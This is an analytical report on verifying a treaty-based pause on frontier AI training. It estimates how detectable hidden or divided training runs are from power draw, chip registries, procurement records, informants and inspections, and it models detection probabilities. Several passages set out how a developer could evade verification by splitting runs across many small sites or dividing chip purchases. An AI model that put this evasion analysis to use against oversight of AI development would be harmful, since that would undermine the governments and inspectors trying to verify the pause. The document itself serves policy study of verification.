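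These three studies and the classifier test are all compatible with a boundary between a few megawatts and a few tens of megawatts. But they only weakly confirm one another, because the studies share many sources and Koopmanschap and Barten build directly on Scher and Thiergart's work. No one has tested this by hiding a set of sites of known size and asking a team to find them.

### Chips that nobody can trace

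*AI 2040*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, includes the most ambitious published plan for finding hidden computing capacity, which starts with sales records. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation and not a prediction. A supplement estimates how much computing a government could keep hidden under such a deal.

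According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a contributor to the scenario, the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centers that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, so they are hard to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC. In another summary, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the relevant computing capacity is in large data centers that governments could require owners to declare.

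Both percentages leave a large remainder. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, and 1.5% of that is about 300,000. The run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier calculations needs 161,000 H100s for 90 days, and the smaller run, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, needs only 12,200. In the scenario, the risk that a government keeps the missing 1.5% is acceptable because a secret project of that size is estimated to need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on forecasts about AI progress that are much less certain than the power calculations.

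The public record is less complete. Of the 20.2 million chips, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million are in China, and 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. At 1.5 kilowatts each, a million chips would draw 1.5 gigawatts, so under that limit a hidden run could still be several times larger than the bigger of the two examples.

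### The treaty threshold in kilowatts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence development, has drafted a treaty that covers much smaller clusters than the studies above. Under the rule in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), owners would have to register "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and accept monitoring. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network.

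Sixteen H100s fill two standard servers. Their power depends on what one counts:

| What the figure includes | Per chip | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone, rated power | 0.7 kW | 11 kW |
| Servers, highest measured average | 0.97 kW | 16 kW |
| Scher and Thiergart's figure for a data center | 1.2 kW | 19 kW |
| Whole site, with cooling and losses | 1.5 kW | 24 kW |

The threshold is therefore about 20 kilowatts, or 24 with the allowance used in the earlier calculations. That is as much as 19 households use and slightly less than an average US office building uses. It is about 1/400 of the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable and 1/12 of Germany's current reporting threshold. More than a million US commercial buildings have average power use in the same band. Rahman warns that developers may arrange their hardware to avoid the registration and monitoring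 that such rules require.

The draft treaty's drafters set the registration threshold at 16 H100s so that ordinary people would never break the rule by accident and unregistered clusters would be too weak to matter alone. At the usual 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit above which the treaty bans training. The drafters did not base the threshold on whether 24 kilowatts could be detected from outside.

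The compute limit set by a ban also affects how visible a violation would be. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in four proposals. The strictest bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, another sets the limit at 10²⁵ and two set it at 10²⁷. A 90-day run at the strictest limit draws about 480 kilowatts in a single building. At 10²⁵ FLOP, it draws 4.8 megawatts, still below the range where the classifier succeeded. At 10²⁷ FLOP, it draws 480 megawatts at one site, or 4.8 megawatts at each of 100 sites. Under the two strictest proposals, power and heat would therefore be poor search tools even for an undivided run.

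The treaty already prohibited divided runs by counting chips that work together as one cluster. But MIRI realized that the owner of a small unregistered site could deny taking part in anything larger, so in 2026 it added a second limit, of 1,280 gigabytes, on the chips' total memory. This is the amount in 16 H100s. Simulations of training over the internet by a MIRI researcher suggest that the new limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret run at frontier scale and forces the developer to use five times as many sites. If the run used the same total energy, each site would draw a fifth as much power and be even harder to find with a meter or camera. MIRI nonetheless expects the change to make the whole operation much easier to detect, because the developer would have to keep many more sites secret.

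### How small risks add up

MIRI's argument is that every additional site gives someone another chance to notice the run. If each site has an independent chance h of discovery per year, the chance that someone finds at least one of n sites within T years is

1 − (1 − h)^(n × T).

A site with a 0.5% chance of being found each year would go undiscovered for 200 years on average. If a run used 200 such sites, the chance of at least one being found would be about 63% in one year and 87% in two. If the run finished in 90 days, the chance would be 22%.

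The 0.5% is an invented number, since nobody has measured the rate for AI sites. The estimate depends heavily on it. At 0.05% per site, the chance of discovery within a year falls to about 10%, and at 5% discovery is almost certain.

The calculation also assumes that a site's risk of being found doesn't depend on its size. In reality, dividing a run adds sites, which raises the chance that at least one is found, but also makes each site fainter, which lowers that chance. The following model compares the two effects. It doesn't come from any of the studies above, and there are no data to fit it to.

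Suppose that a site's yearly rate of discovery varies as p^a, where p is its power. The exponent a measures how quickly the risk falls as the site shrinks. If a is 0, power makes no difference. If a is 1, halving the power halves the risk, and if a is 2, halving the power cuts the risk to a quarter. The energy of the whole run, E, is fixed, so each site draws p = E ÷ (n × T). The expected number of discoveries is then proportional to

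n × T × p^a = E^a × (n × T)^(1 − a).

Dividing a run raises n, and stretching it over a longer time raises T. Either change lowers the expected number of discoveries only if a is greater than 1. If a is less than 1, the extra sites or months add more risk than the lower power at each site removes.

The table gives the chance of at least one discovery for a run of fixed energy. A site-year is one site operating for one year. The rates are set to give one expected discovery per 200 site-years, as in the example above.

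| Exponent a | 20 site-years | 200 site-years | 2,000 site-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 63% | 96% |
| 1 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 96% | 63% | 27% |
| 2 | over 99% | 63% | 10% |

In the same model, MIRI's memory limit makes detection more likely only if a is below 1. Five times as many sites would multiply the expected number of discoveries by 5 if a were 0 and by 2.2 if a were 0.5. The limit would not affect detection if a were 1 and would make it less likely if a were higher, though the developer would still have to pay more.

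### What the exponent depends on

The exponent a probably varies with site size. Koopmanschap and Barten's sharp drop around 10 megawatts implies a high value there. To illustrate with invented rates, if the expected number of discoveries per site and year fell from 0.5 at 10 megawatts to 0.01 at 1 megawatt, a would be about 1.7 over that range. Below 1 megawatt, a camera would already find so few sites that making them smaller would hardly lower the rate. If it fell only from 0.01 to 0.005 between 1 megawatt and 100 kilowatts, a would be about 0.3, and dividing the run further would raise the total risk again. The same pattern should hold for any instrument that works well on sites above some size and hardly at all on smaller ones.

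The exponent also depends on how discovery happens. A landlord, an electrician or a disgruntled employee may notice a small site about as easily as a medium-sized one. Adding a constant risk b for such causes gives

expected discoveries = b × n × T + c × E^a × (n × T)^(1 − a),

where c sets the strength of the instruments. The first part grows with every site and every month, however faint the sites become. A government that wants to deter divided runs could therefore gain more from raising b, for example by rewarding informants, than from buying better thermal cameras.

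Holding the energy fixed favors a developer who divides a run, because low-communication training needs more computation as the number of sites grows. By Epoch AI's naive extrapolation, the energy rises as n^0.195, which changes the exponent of n from 1 − a to 1 − 0.805 × a. Dividing the run then lowers the expected number of discoveries only if a exceeds about 1.24. Stretching the run over a longer time still lowers that number only if a exceeds 1, but a developer who takes too long falls behind rivals with newer chips and methods.

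Some of the risk of discovery comes from setup, because deliveries, electrical work and the request for a new connection happen mainly before training starts. If each of 200 sites had a 1% chance of exposure during setup, the chance of at least one discovery before training began would be 87%. Dividing a run among more sites increases this risk, but making the run longer does not.

### When the risks are not independent

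The sites of a divided run have the same developer and may have the same chip supplier, staff and type of building, so something that protects one site may protect them all. Suppose a run has 200 sites, and observers are equally likely to have no working method or to have one that finds each site with a probability of 1% a year. The average is still 0.5% per site, but the chance of at least one discovery in a year is 43%, instead of the 63% it would be if discoveries were independent. Even after many years, it can't rise above 50%. An observer who multiplied the average risk by the number of sites would overestimate the chance of finding the run.

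The same dependence makes some discoveries more valuable. An investigator who finds one site through a supplier's invoices may find the other 199 in the same records. MIRI expects that inspections could link one site to the rest of the network. This expectation has some basis, because the sites have to communicate and somebody has to buy the chips and pay the bills.

But investigators who find a site may not recognize it as part of a prohibited run, because they may see only two servers, which the owner is allowed to have. If half of the discoveries lead investigators to recognize the run, and half of those lead them to the other sites, the chance of exposing the whole run within a year drops from 63% to 22% in the example with 200 sites. If investigators could recognize the run only by comparing two separate finds, the chance would be 26% within one year and 59% within two.

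Discovery of one site does the developer little harm unless it exposes more of the network. Closing one of 200 equal sites removes 0.5% of the computing capacity, and projects such as Covenant-72B have already trained models while participants joined and left. The developer mainly worries about exposure of the whole network, so estimates of the chance of finding a first site can make a verification system look much stronger than it is.

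Wasil and colleagues want verification to give warning before a country gains a meaningful advantage from breaking the rules. At a rate of one expected discovery a year, the first would come after a year on average, long after a 90-day run had ended. Investigators could still punish the developer, but they couldn't prevent the training, and copies of the finished model might already be elsewhere.

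### Records, informants and inspections

The most common responses to divided training don't depend on power or heat. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) identifies computing power as one of the most promising points for verifying what developers do, either by controlling where AI hardware goes or by changing its design. Scher and Thiergart likewise recommend focusing more on tracking chips than on monitoring data centers, although they would do both.

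A chip registry would follow each AI chip from the factory to a monitored facility. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is practical because few companies can make the chips. TSMC fabricates nearly all the advanced processors, three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Dividing a run among sites doesn't help a developer hide it from the registry, since 12,200 missing chips leave the same gap whether they are in one building or a hundred. A developer could make the gap smaller by training for longer on fewer chips. The registry's main weakness is the millions of chips that companies sold before it began.

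Even without a registry, procurement records can reveal a gap between the chips a company bought and the chips in its data centers. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting which suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it imported from Nvidia. Ten thousand H100s would draw 15 megawatts, but procurement records can reveal such a gap even if the chips are switched off. The records don't show where the missing chips are. US authorities have tried to locate chips by hiding trackers in selected shipments, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that the government track sales of American chips and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing without another country's cooperation.

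Wasil and colleagues add customs data and bank reports of unusual purchases. These sources would work best for large orders. A company that buys 12,200 chips in one transaction attracts more attention than a hundred apparently unrelated companies that buy 122 each, so dividing the purchases can make this method less effective, much as dividing the run makes a power threshold less effective.

Whistleblowing may be the detection method that benefits most from a large number of sites. If 50 people know what a run is for and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report is 64%. With 200 people, it is 98%. MIRI argues that a secret run under its treaty would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians to visit them, so nobody could be sure that all the technicians would stay silent. The argument is weaker if most technicians know only that they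 are repairing servers. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear, because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

Money can change that loyalty. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties resulting from their reports. In 2016, three people who exposed the misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch received $83 million from a $415 million settlement. However, financial staff in the United States could rely on legal protection that a technician working on a secret government project might not have.

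Inspectors can determine what the chips are doing, but only at the sites they visit. MIRI's treaty would allow both random inspections and challenge inspections, which one country demands at a place it suspects. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. If 100 training sites were hidden among 100,000 similar buildings, 18 random visits would have less than a 2% chance of reaching any of them.

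Power records could make those visits far more useful, even if they proved nothing by themselves. In the earlier example, which had the same numbers of sites and buildings, a test flagged 90 real sites and 1,000 ordinary customers. If inspectors chose their 18 visits at random from that list, they would have about a 79% chance of reaching at least one training site. This estimate assumes that the test has a false alarm rate of 1% and that utilities in the inspected country hand over honest records.
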